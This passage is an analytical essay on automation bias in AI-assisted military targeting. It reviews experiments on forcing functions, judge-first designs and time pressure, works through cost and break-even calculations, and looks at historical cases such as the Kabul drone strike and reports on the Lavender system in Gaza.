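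The effect of the extra detail is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But if details make people as willing to approve the AI's strikes as an officer's, they help only when the AI's recommendations are as reliable as the officer's. Two reports about ammunition would look like useful detail on the warehouse screen, even though both came from one informant.

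In an experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, officer cadets in Australia watched filmed scenes as the gunner of a remote weapon and decided whether to shoot a person who came into view. Some clips carried text labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the cadets' decisions. With only 54 cadets in one round and 27 in another, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers limit their conclusion to simple scenes in which people trust their own eyes.

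That limit may explain why the studies disagree. Both groups of cadets could check the machine against something on the screen, while the drone participants had only their memory. The warehouse case falls in between, because the evidence of the mistake is in files that the analyst has to open. Training probably helps most when the evidence is in view, and showing the picture's date and the reports' origin on the screen would bring the warehouse case closer to the cadets' situation.

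### Clinicians and mental health emergencies

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* is a clearer test of whether professional experience protects people from bad advice. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, neither group's decisions were biased. When a biased algorithm made recommendations, both groups chose to send the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

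The wording of the system's output mattered more than people's expertise. When the same biased system flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions. This suggests that a targeting display may be safer if it shows "army trucks at the doors" rather than "military depot, recommend strike". The Australian result fits this, since the labels there described the scene and left the decision to the cadet.

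Three forcing functions failed to counter a biased AI in a 373-person experiment on a similar problem, psychiatric patients' risk of violence, which Shrika Vejandla and colleagues published in 2026. The failure was particularly marked among people with a low need for cognition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, don't say whether the participants were clinicians, so it is better evidence about this type of decision than about professionals.

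One possible explanation is that slowing down helps people find mistakes they can see, such as a missing ingredient on a plate. There is no such visible mistake in a biased estimate of how dangerous someone is. The same could be true when an AI rates men of a certain age in a certain district as likely fighters.

Experts' own views also affect which advice they accept. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched the psychologists' own judgment. This is sensible when the psychologist is right, but it suggests that an analyst who has already judged a site to be a depot is especially unlikely to question an AI that agrees.

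### Who gains from being made to think?

It is only partly right that forcing helps people who enjoy thinking and does little for everyone else, a claim usually based on the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by need for cognition, measured with a four-item questionnaire. The table shows how often each group was right when the AI was wrong, with ordinary explanations and with forcing functions.

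| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Both choices right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

Both groups became much better at spotting the ingredient that the AI had missed. Only the high group improved significantly on the full answer, which also required choosing the best substitute. Each figure in the bottom row has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between the nine-point and three-point gains could well be due to chance.

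One interpretation is that forcing made both groups notice the mistake, but noticing it was not enough to work out the right answer. If so, the low group would do better in targeting than the bottom row suggests, because an analyst who notices that the picture is old can refuse to approve the strike until someone finds out what the building is.

Other evidence is mixed. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a high need for cognition were better at resisting the chatbot when it was wrong, and the violence-risk study found a similar difference. But in Cau's (2025) study of AI-assisted loan decisions, people with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental load.

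An armed force could in principle select analysts for this trait. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes it as stable, which suggests that a short course won't change it much. But the evidence seems too thin to justify selection, and candidates could easily guess which answers to a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking would get them the job. It would be safer to use the questionnaire in a trial, to check that a design doesn't work only for the people who needed it least. The paper focuses on AI support that adapts to the user, which would avoid turning anyone away, but a force would first need to know which design suits whom.

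Professionals may tolerate these designs better than online workers do. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects people in medicine and law to accept more friction than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand effort. This is plausible for targeting staff too, but it is only a prediction.

### Training as well as forcing

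Unlike any on-screen aid, training still works when the screen has nothing to show. The Navy officers whom Cohen and colleagues trained for 90 minutes learned to ask what a real attack should involve. An analyst with that habit might ask what is next to the warehouse, even though no prompt mentions the clinic.

Training also depends on students remembering it at the right moment, and it has had mixed results in medicine. The Navy researchers tested officers soon after the course, so their results don't show whether the habit lasts. An on-screen prompt can remind people when they need it, which is another reason to combine prompts with training.

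Analysts may also lose skills that they rarely use. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe one form of this, moral deskilling, in which people who regularly hand ethical decisions to a system gradually lose the ability to make them. Judge-first designs therefore have a second purpose, because an analyst who has to assess every building before seeing the AI's answer gets daily practice, even on days when the AI makes no mistakes. I doubt that a token first answer gives any of that benefit, but it would be useful to know.

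### Do the effects wear off?

Doctors who see too many automatic warnings start to dismiss them without reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions alert fatigue when discussing studies in which cognitive forcing may have made automation bias worse.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues review some research on computer security warnings. People gradually tune out a warning they see repeatedly, though changing its appearance slows this. They are also more likely to disregard a message that interrupts a task than one that arrives at a quieter moment. Designs that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

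Few designs would be easier to tune out than a judge-first form that asks the same two questions about every building. Varying the questions would probably help, as would asking them between assessments, when an interruption is less disruptive.

A more accurate AI could make overreliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The AI in the meal experiment was wrong one time in four, so participants were often reminded that it could fail. If an analyst instead saw 20 recommendations a day and one in 50 was wrong, the analyst would see a wrong one every two and a half days on average, and 49 of every 50 prompts would accompany a correct recommendation.

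None of the experiments described so far followed people for weeks while they used one of these designs. Most lasted a single session, and the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. If the effect fades, these results could greatly overstate the long-term benefit. As an invented example, suppose that a design initially catches 30 extra wrong recommendations in every 100, and that this gain shrinks by a tenth each week. It would catch about 8 extra after 12 weeks and about 2 after six months. Practice might instead make people better at checking, and a 15-minute experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities.

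### The missing experiment

A useful trial would recruit serving targeting staff and randomly assign them to one of five screens: the recommendation alone, the recommendation after a plain 30-second wait, a judge-first form, a critic with access to the files, or an evidence-gap display. Half of each group would first take a short course in finding gaps and conflicts in evidence, so the trial could test training and screens separately and together.

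Everyone would assess 20 old cases a week for ten weeks, using only cases whose outcomes investigators have since established. If 5% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, each person would see ten wrong ones among 200. Some of the wrong ones should contain a flaw that the files reveal, such as two reports from the same informant. Others should contain a flaw that no record shows, like the clinic, to test whether people check less carefully when a screen flags nothing. Participants have to be able to answer "not enough evidence".

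The number of people needed is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 35%, researchers would need about 170 wrong recommendations per screen if every answer were independent. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the number has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong recommendations each person sees and ρ is the correlation between that person's answers. To measure the effect separately in the first and last five weeks, m would be 5. If ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, which gives about 306 wrong recommendations, or 62 people, per screen. That makes about 310 people in total. Showing that the effect had shrunk between the two halves would take more. The Israeli study recruited over 2,000, though asking for ten weeks of someone's time is a much bigger request.

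The researchers would count how often participants accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones, and agree before the trial how to weigh the two errors. They would also record how long each case took. Some sessions should come at the end of a night shift, and some should include a commander who can overrule the analyst. Nobody can ethically reproduce the fear of an incoming missile, so the results would apply better to a planning cell than to a ship under attack. A final session without AI would show whether people's own judgment had improved or declined.

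Researchers should run the cases inside ordinary training exercises if possible, with participants' general consent beforehand, because people who know that a study is about AI mistakes will look for them.

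## How much time do these designs cost, and when is the cost worth paying?

In the experiments that timed it, making a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation added seconds to a decision, though checking a real target would probably take minutes. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends mostly on how often the AI is wrong and whether the target will still be there afterwards.

### Seconds per decision

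The best measurements come from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens, each with its own symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted copying either of the last two as overreliance. Some participants saw the recommendation and a short reason along with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing the recommendation.

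In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Those under time pressure saw a countdown with a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time pressure, advice shown at once | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| No time pressure, judge-first | 79 | 36% | 79% |
| Time pressure, advice shown at once | 41 | 59% | 74% |
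| Time pressure, judge-first | 55 | 44% | 76% |

Without the countdown, the two designs did not differ reliably on any measure. With the countdown, judging first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and cut overreliance by 15 percentage points. At those speeds, someone who judged first would finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes, and someone who saw the advice at once would finish about 29. Under time pressure, the judge-first design added more time, but it was also more useful, because hurried people copied bad advice much more often when they saw it from the start.

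The average scores were about the same, so the people who avoided the AI's bad answers must sometimes have chosen other bad ones or turned down good advice. People without AI took 44 seconds under time pressure and scored only 51%.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. Judging first took about 17 seconds longer in both kinds of block. People who had worked under the countdown kept up their speed after it disappeared. An analyst who spends the morning on time-sensitive targets might therefore rush deliberate targets in the afternoon, even with hours available.

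These times don't transfer directly to targeting, because everything needed to solve a puzzle was on the screen, whereas the analyst assessing the warehouse has to go through the files. However, Swaroop and colleagues note that the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment took about the same time whichever way they worked.

Effort at the start may also save time later. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week from summaries of four sources. The participants then judged, without AI, whether eight short AI-written passages represented those sources soundly. One group had a chatbot that would write text from the beginning. Another could ask a chatbot for guidance, but it would not write for them until their essay contained a position and an argument for it. The second group spent longer writing and less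 time judging the passages, and total time did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Another group got the chatbot after the same delays, regardless of what they had written. They judged the passages more slowly than people who had to write something first, which suggests that the early work, not the waiting, saved the time. But the researchers recruited this group later, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. If the effect carries over to targeting, an analyst who has read the files before seeing the word "depot" might answer a commander's questions about the strike more quickly.

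### Effort and dislike

People seem to mind forcing functions less than their reputation suggests. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate the system on five-point scales after each set of meals. Participants found the task about as difficult with forcing functions (2.84) as with ordinary explanations (2.86), and considerably harder without AI (3.66). They found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64), trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though the differences in trust and keenness could be due to chance.

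The dislike came mostly from people with a high need for cognition. Their trust fell from 3.89 with ordinary explanations to 3.56 with forcing functions, and their willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Other people's ratings barely changed. Yet the high-need group also gained the most accuracy. They may feel that they were already thinking and resent the interruption. A military that selected analysts for this trait might therefore hear more complaints about forcing functions than one that didn't.

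Participants gave these ratings after about a dozen meals, and the burden may build up over a longer period. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, using a series of personal finance decisions. They gave one group AI advice on every decision and the other group advice on only some. They told the second group that the AI advised selectively, but they chose the decisions without advice at random, and the advice was always sound.

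People who considered themselves experts and received advice on every decision accepted less of it as the session went on. Withholding advice on some decisions slowed this decline, apparently because people less often had to reconcile the AI's advice with their own judgment. People who rated their expertise as low tended to accept less advice when the AI sometimes gave none.

Fewer prompts might likewise help analysts take each one seriously. But because none of the advice was bad, the experiment can't show whether the self-rated experts got better at using advice or just became more willing to accept it.

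A forced wait has its own problems. In *To Use or Not to Use*, an experiment with 508 people, participants sometimes gave up on a useful AI too early and sometimes waited too long for it, depending on how slow it was. People may also see a slow answer as more thoughtful. Washington Square News (2026) quotes a researcher who studied AI response times as saying that designers who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow".

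The waiting screen in the meal experiment, which said that the AI was processing the image, could have had this effect. A message such as "Look at the evidence; the recommendation will appear in 30 seconds" would avoid the risk without adding any delay.

### What hurrying does to people with AI advice

Time pressure usually makes people follow AI advice more, including bad advice, but the effect depends on when they are hurried.

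In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course. They saw an AI's prediction with each student's details and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. The researchers reversed some of the AI's predictions, choosing cases where people knew enough to notice. People rejected 48% of these wrong predictions with 10 seconds and 67% with 25.

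Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, report an apparently opposite result. Their participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision.

The two results fit together if time helps people move away from whichever answer they started with, which was the AI's for Rastogi and colleagues' participants and their own for Cao and colleagues' participants. If so, a judge-first design needs to allow time both for the first judgment and for considering the AI's reply. An analyst who has ten minutes to assess the warehouse but five seconds to consider the AI's reply will probably keep their first answer, right or wrong. That would worsen the tendency, seen among the radiologists, to stick with a wrong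 first answer.

Time pressure affects experienced professionals too, and it may increase one source of error while reducing another. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a timer. The experts relied more on the AI when the timer was running. Without the timer, they were especially inclined to follow the AI when its estimate matched their own earlier mistake, but time pressure appeared to weaken that tendency.

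A little evidence comes from military tasks. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), people matched missiles to missions under time limits that tightened towards the end. They used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Using the automation more may be sensible when there is less time, so it is not necessarily overreliance.

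Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Acting as drone operators, they had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. Afterwards they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75 without AI advice and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4.

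These drops are small but worrying, since people who feel less responsible have less reason to check the advice. The researchers expected time pressure to increase overreliance, but they don't report how often participants accepted bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which people screened X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. They did worse with less time, whether or not they had software to help. In another experiment, by Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions were worse at noticing the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

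### A break-even rule

Because forcing functions tend to help when the AI is wrong and do slight harm when it is right, their effect on total accuracy depends on how often it is wrong. Let p be the AI's error rate, g the gain in accuracy from forcing when the AI is wrong, and l the loss when it is right. Forcing raises total accuracy when

p × g > (1 − p) × l

which is the same as

p > l / (g + l)

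In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy on the ingredient from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong, which gives a rough value for g of 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.19.

For l, the overall averages imply how accurate people were when the AI was right, because it was wrong on a quarter of the meals:

- **Ordinary explanations:** (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72
- **Forcing functions:** (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

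So l is about 0.05, and the threshold is

0.05 / (0.19 + 0.05) ≈ 21%

Forcing lowers total accuracy if the AI's error rate is below the break-even threshold. In the experiment, the AI was wrong 25% of the time, just above that threshold, which fits the small rise in overall accuracy from 56% to 57%.

A force would probably not use a targeting system that was wrong one time in five, so by this standard forcing would rarely be worthwhile. But total accuracy gives both errors the same weight. If a wrong acceptance counts w times as much as a wrong rejection, the threshold becomes

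p > l / (w × g + l)

With w at 10, it is 0.05 / (1.9 + 0.05), or about 2.6%.

By the same formula, if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, forcing is worthwhile only if wrongly accepting a strike recommendation counts at least 5 times as much as wrongly rejecting one. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, it has to count about 26 times as much. Some commanders would accept a ratio of 26 for a target next to a clinic but not for one in an empty field, which is a reason to use forcing for only some decisions.

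The least reliable number in this calculation is l, which comes from two averages, 56% and 57%, that did not differ significantly and each have a standard error of about two points. An error of two points in either average would change l by nearly three points. If l were 0.10, the thresholds would be 34% when the two kinds of error count equally and 5% when a wrong acceptance counts ten times as much. If l were zero, forcing would be worthwhile at any error rate.

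The thresholds also depend on the choice of measure. On the full answer, which included the substitute ingredient, the same method gives a g of 0.06 and an l of about 0.047, so the thresholds are about 44% and 7%. This measure is probably less relevant to targeting, because an analyst can refuse a strike without knowing what the building really is.

The rule also assumes that g and l stay the same as the AI improves, which is unlikely if people who rarely see a mistake overrely more or stop paying attention to the prompts. It also treats a rejection as final. If an analyst writes "can't tell" and orders a new picture, a correct recommendation may only be delayed, which would make l smaller than the meal experiment suggests.

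### Labour and delay

Extra review uses up staff time, and it also postpones the strike. It is easy to confuse the two, but they have different remedies.

Labour is simple to calculate. The table shows what various amounts of extra time per target would add up to for 1,000 targets.

| Extra time per target | Reviewer-hours | People on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds (judging first, hurried puzzles) | 4 | 1 |
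| 30 seconds (the forced wait) | 8 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 14 |

An analyst might be able to look at the date and origin of each source in two minutes if the screen already shows them, and to open the files and ask a colleague about them in ten minutes. Both figures are guesses, since the experiments did not time anything like this.

In the meal experiment, forcing cut agreement with the AI's wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points. If the AI is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 targets, the same reduction would mean 8 fewer wrong strikes. Each wrong strike avoided would take about four reviewer-hours at two minutes per target, or about 21 at ten minutes. Reviewers would also turn down about 48 good targets, at least at first. The staff time looks small compared with the harm of a wrong strike, so the lost targets are the more serious objection.

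The delay depends on how the force organises the work. If planners choose deliberate targets days ahead, fourteen people working in parallel can review 1,000 of them in one shift without delaying any aircraft. Waiting for a new picture of the warehouse could take a day, but the analyst can assess other buildings in the meantime.

This works only if there are enough reviewers. If 1,000 targets arrive evenly over 24 hours, one arrives every 86 seconds, and ten-minute reviews would keep seven people busy around the clock. Five people on duty would finish 720 and leave 280 for the next day. The evidence would age while those targets waited, so a review meant to catch old pictures could lead to approvals based on even older ones.

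Adding reviewers doesn't help much with a time-sensitive target, because one person's thinking can't easily be split among several. If missile launchers stay for 20 minutes on average and could drive away at any moment, a 14-second delay would lose about 1% of them, a two-minute delay about 10%, and a ten-minute delay about 39%.

These losses raise the AI error rate above which forcing is worthwhile. With the values from the meal experiment and wrong acceptances counting ten times as much, a two-minute delay raises that threshold from 2.6% to about 6%, and a ten-minute delay raises it to about 14%. These figures ignore any wrong strikes that the delay itself would prevent. A short judge-first step can therefore make sense even for a time-sensitive target, provided the evidence is already on the screen, but a long one makes sense only if the AI is often wrong or the possible harm is very great.

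### Forcing only some decisions

Because the benefit varies so much between targets, a natural compromise is to interrupt people only when it matters most. Buçinca and colleagues suggested this, partly because people might refuse to use a system that interrupted them every time.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls the idea selective friction. In its version, the person always sees the model's prediction, and a yellow flag appears when that prediction is uncertain. In targeting, the flag could instead open a judge-first form or a list of evidence gaps. Other conditions could trigger it, such as a high estimate of civilian harm, a picture more than a month old, or reports that all come from one source.

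Suppose again that the AI is wrong about 50 of 1,000 targets, and that a set of triggers selects 200 targets, including 35 of those 50. The error rate is then 17.5% among the selected targets and about 1.9% among the rest. With a threshold of 2.6%, forcing is worth the time only for the selected targets. A ten-minute review of those 200 takes about 33 reviewer-hours, compared with 167 for all 1,000. The benefit depends on how well the triggers pick out errors. If they picked 200 targets at random, the force would save the same amount of labour, but the review would cover only about 10 of the 50 errors.

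#### What the tests found

The most direct test is the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people. They showed mathematically that if more time improves decisions when the AI has low confidence and worsens them when it has high confidence, the best policy is to spend as little time as possible on high-confidence cases and the remaining time on low-confidence ones. They then tested this policy on the student predictions, giving people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Comparison groups had either 17.5 seconds every time or a random mix of 10 and 25.

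Overall accuracy was 61% to 62% in every group. The policy made a difference only when people also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who saw the confidence label were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI and 61.8% for people working without AI. The extra time and the label therefore recovered only part of what people lost by seeing the AI's answer. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because no group saw the label without the extra time.

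Swaroop and colleagues also studied whether to adapt the design to the person. Some people copied the AI's bad answers much more often than others, and their rate in the first half of the session predicted their rate in the second. Among the half who copied more, answering before seeing the advice raised scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% under time pressure. The other half did about as well when they saw the advice immediately, and they were faster.

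This suggests that software could learn within a few dozen decisions which users need slowing down. But the finding is exploratory, comes from a few people per comparison, and relied on the researchers knowing the right answers. A targeting system would have to use old cases with known outcomes. Analysts might also resent a system that publicly labeled them careful or careless.

#### What happens to the other decisions

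Selective friction could make people less careful with the targets it leaves alone. The two experiments give conflicting hints about this.

Swaroop and colleagues gave one group a random mixture of no AI, advice shown at once and judge-first. Without time pressure, this group overrelied on the advice shown at once more than people who always saw it that way. The researchers attribute this to scarcity, since people seem to value advice more when they don't always get it. The effect disappeared under time pressure, when people were already overrelying more.

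Rastogi and colleagues found nearly the reverse. People given extra time for the doubtful cases without being told why agreed with the AI on only 84% of the confident cases, compared with about 88% in the comparison groups. The researchers suspect the long pauses made the AI look worse than it was. Explaining the pauses reduced the problem, so a targeting screen should probably show the reason for an interruption, for example "picture is 14 months old".

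#### Errors that the trigger misses

The most serious risk is that the system deciding when to interrupt will miss its own errors. *Unequal Uncertainty* assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, but in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment the AI's estimates were only partly accurate. The AI was right on 60% of all 40 cases and 70% of the 20 confident ones, so 6 of its 16 errors were in the cases where people had the least time. People working alone got only about 30% of those 6 cases right, so more time might not have helped.

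The warehouse recommendation would also fail to set off a trigger based on the model's uncertainty, because the assistant's confidence is high. Triggers based on records, such as the picture's date, and on possible harm are safer because the model's errors don't affect them. They would still miss a clinic that appears in no database, because the estimate of civilian harm would not include it.

One partial remedy is to force a full review of a random sample of the unselected targets. In the earlier example, reviewing 5% of the 800 remaining targets would mean 40 reviews of ten minutes each, or about seven reviewer-hours. On average, the sample would include fewer than one of the 15 missed errors, so it would directly prevent few wrong strikes. But over a month at that rate, the reviews would cover about 22 such errors. If reviewers recognised most of them, the force would learn roughly how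 often its triggers fail and on what kind of target.

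## What have militaries done with checks on their own judgment?

Armed forces assigned people to question official conclusions long before software made recommendations. Their record includes factors that the experiments leave out, such as rank, careers, real deadlines and years of repetition. But it is skewed, because inquiries follow disasters, while a strike that a sceptic stopped rarely becomes public. The record is therefore better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they work.

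### Israel's devil's-advocate office

In autumn 1973, Israel's military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. When Egyptian troops massed near the Suez Canal, senior analysts thought they were there for an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, found that the intelligence chiefs had held on to their theory despite the evidence against it.

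Military intelligence then set up a small review department, usually known as the devil's-advocate office. Yosef Kuperwasser, who once led the research division, described it in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its officers criticise other departments' assessments and write papers that argue the opposite. They also write about sudden, unexpected turns for the worse. The office picks experienced officers whom the analysts respect, and their memos go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

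In theory, this avoids some of the problems that experiments found with machine critics. The officers can presumably read the underlying intelligence, whereas the critic that Chiang and colleagues tested was given only the AI's prediction. Direct access to the top leadership should also stop a colonel from suppressing an objection.

Israel's devil's-advocate office did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault on southern Israel more than a year before the attack. In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary, and another analyst replied by recalling the surprise attack of 1973. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the office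 also warned in the weeks before the 2023 attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation.

If those reports are right, people raised both sincere and assigned dissent, and neither changed the prevailing view. The analyst's objection was the kind that research favours, because it was sincere and pointed to specific evidence. A more senior officer's judgment still prevailed, much as the seniors' judgment did in the Korean experiments. People can discount a warning from the office for a different reason, which is that objecting is the office's job.

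One failure does not show that the office was useless. To judge it, an outsider would need to know how often it objected over fifty years, how often it was right, and how often anyone changed an assessment as a result. A record of correct warnings would not be enough, because an office that objected to everything would have warned of every disaster, along with many that never happened.

### The US Army's red-teaming school

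A red team is a group that challenges an organisation's plans, either by playing the enemy or by attacking the assumptions behind them. In 2004 the US Army opened a red-teaming school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. It trained officers to question a staff's thinking from the inside and published its methods in a public handbook.

Several of the methods closely resemble the interface designs. In "think-write-share", everyone in a meeting writes down their view before anyone speaks, which is a paper version of a judge-first design. In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, planners imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. This is close to the Navy's crystal-ball exercise. Students also learned to list a plan's assumptions and ask what would happen if each one were false.

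The Army closed the school in 2021. No published study seems to compare staffs with and without its graduates, so it is hard to say what the Army lost. The benefit of such training is mostly the mistakes it prevents, which makes it hard to defend in a budget.

Micah Zenko, who studied red teams in armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies for a 2015 book, concluded that they work only if the boss wants them and is willing to act on bad news. He also advised using them no more than necessary, since constant challenge wears a staff down. An interface can impose a pause even if the commander doesn't want one, but people can still ignore what it turns up.

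### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport. The US had intelligence suggesting another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla. A strike team followed such a car for about eight hours and mistook its driver's errands for preparations for a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and what the team took for explosives were probably containers of water.

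Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war, and blamed mistakes in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. Footage showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child would have been easy to miss in real time. He recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias in strike cells, and suggested giving someone in the room the job of questioning the team's conclusion.

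No AI recommendation misled this team. People can reach a wrong answer on their own and then interpret new evidence to fit it, as an analyst does after reading "depot". Each observation was consistent with the man being a bomber, but most were just as consistent with an aid worker's day. White Corollas, for example, were among the most common cars in Kabul. A display that listed the evidence under two headings, "bomber" and "someone running errands", would have shown that very little of it distinguished between the two.

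The case also suggests that a time-sensitive target can leave time for review. The team had to make the final decision within minutes, but it had watched the car for most of a day, and a sceptic could have worked during those hours without delaying the decision. The team might not have listened, though, because it expected an attack at any moment, and waiting too long could have meant another bombing at the airport.

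### The 2022 civilian-harm plan

In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. To address misidentified targets, the plan committed the Pentagon to countering cognitive biases, including confirmation bias, in part by using red teams in the targeting process. This extended Said's suggestion from one strike cell to the whole targeting process. In December 2023 the Pentagon put the plan's main commitments into a standing instruction.

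The plan also tried to supply information that strike staff often lacked. Staff were to map where civilians were in real time and analyse the risks in depth before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). That would help with the hardest gap in the warehouse case, a clinic missing from every target database, because someone would be assigned to check what surrounds the target.

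The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, months before the war with Iran. More than a dozen current and former national security officials told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and widened the target categories. Current and former officials believed that the 2022 policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the following year.

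That belief is plausible, but some of these people may have worked on the programme, and the Pentagon had no time to test it because the instruction was little more than a year old when the cuts began. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's own count for 2025, but that count can't confirm or refute the belief either. Civilian deaths depend heavily on how much bombing there was and where, and the count leaves out the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

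### Approval times in Gaza

The best-known account of people approving an AI's targets in wartime is the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's report on Lavender, a system that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published the report, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, in April 2024. According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and described the human role as a "stamp of approval".

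Checking for a man's voice catches one type of error, since the armed groups have few or no women fighters. It would not catch the other errors the officers described, such as misidentifying a police or civil-defence worker whose communications resembled a militant's, or a relative who had inherited a militant's phone.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions.

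Part of this disagreement may be about rules versus practice. A rule can require an independent examination, but a busy officer may spend only 20 seconds on it. Accounts from six anonymous officers can't show how common that was, and an institution accused of war crimes has reasons to describe its rules rather than what its officers actually do. Records of how long each approval took would settle much of the dispute.

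If the officers are right, the reviews were shorter than the 41 seconds that hurried participants in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues spent on a puzzle about medicines for aliens. The officers also said that a sample check had found Lavender to be wrong about 10% of the time. At that error rate, the values from the meal experiment imply that forcing is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance counts at least 2.4 times as much as a wrong rejection. Almost anyone would give a wrong acceptance at least that much weight when the decision is whether to kill someone.

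Checking each of 37,000 people for ten minutes would have taken about 6,200 hours, or 17 people working 12-hour shifts for a month, so labour would not have been a great obstacle. But ten minutes might not be enough to find out who is using a phone, so a useful check could have taken much longer.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first in which the US military relied on Maven for a very large air campaign. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Al-Monitor (2026). By 11 March the total was 5,500. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

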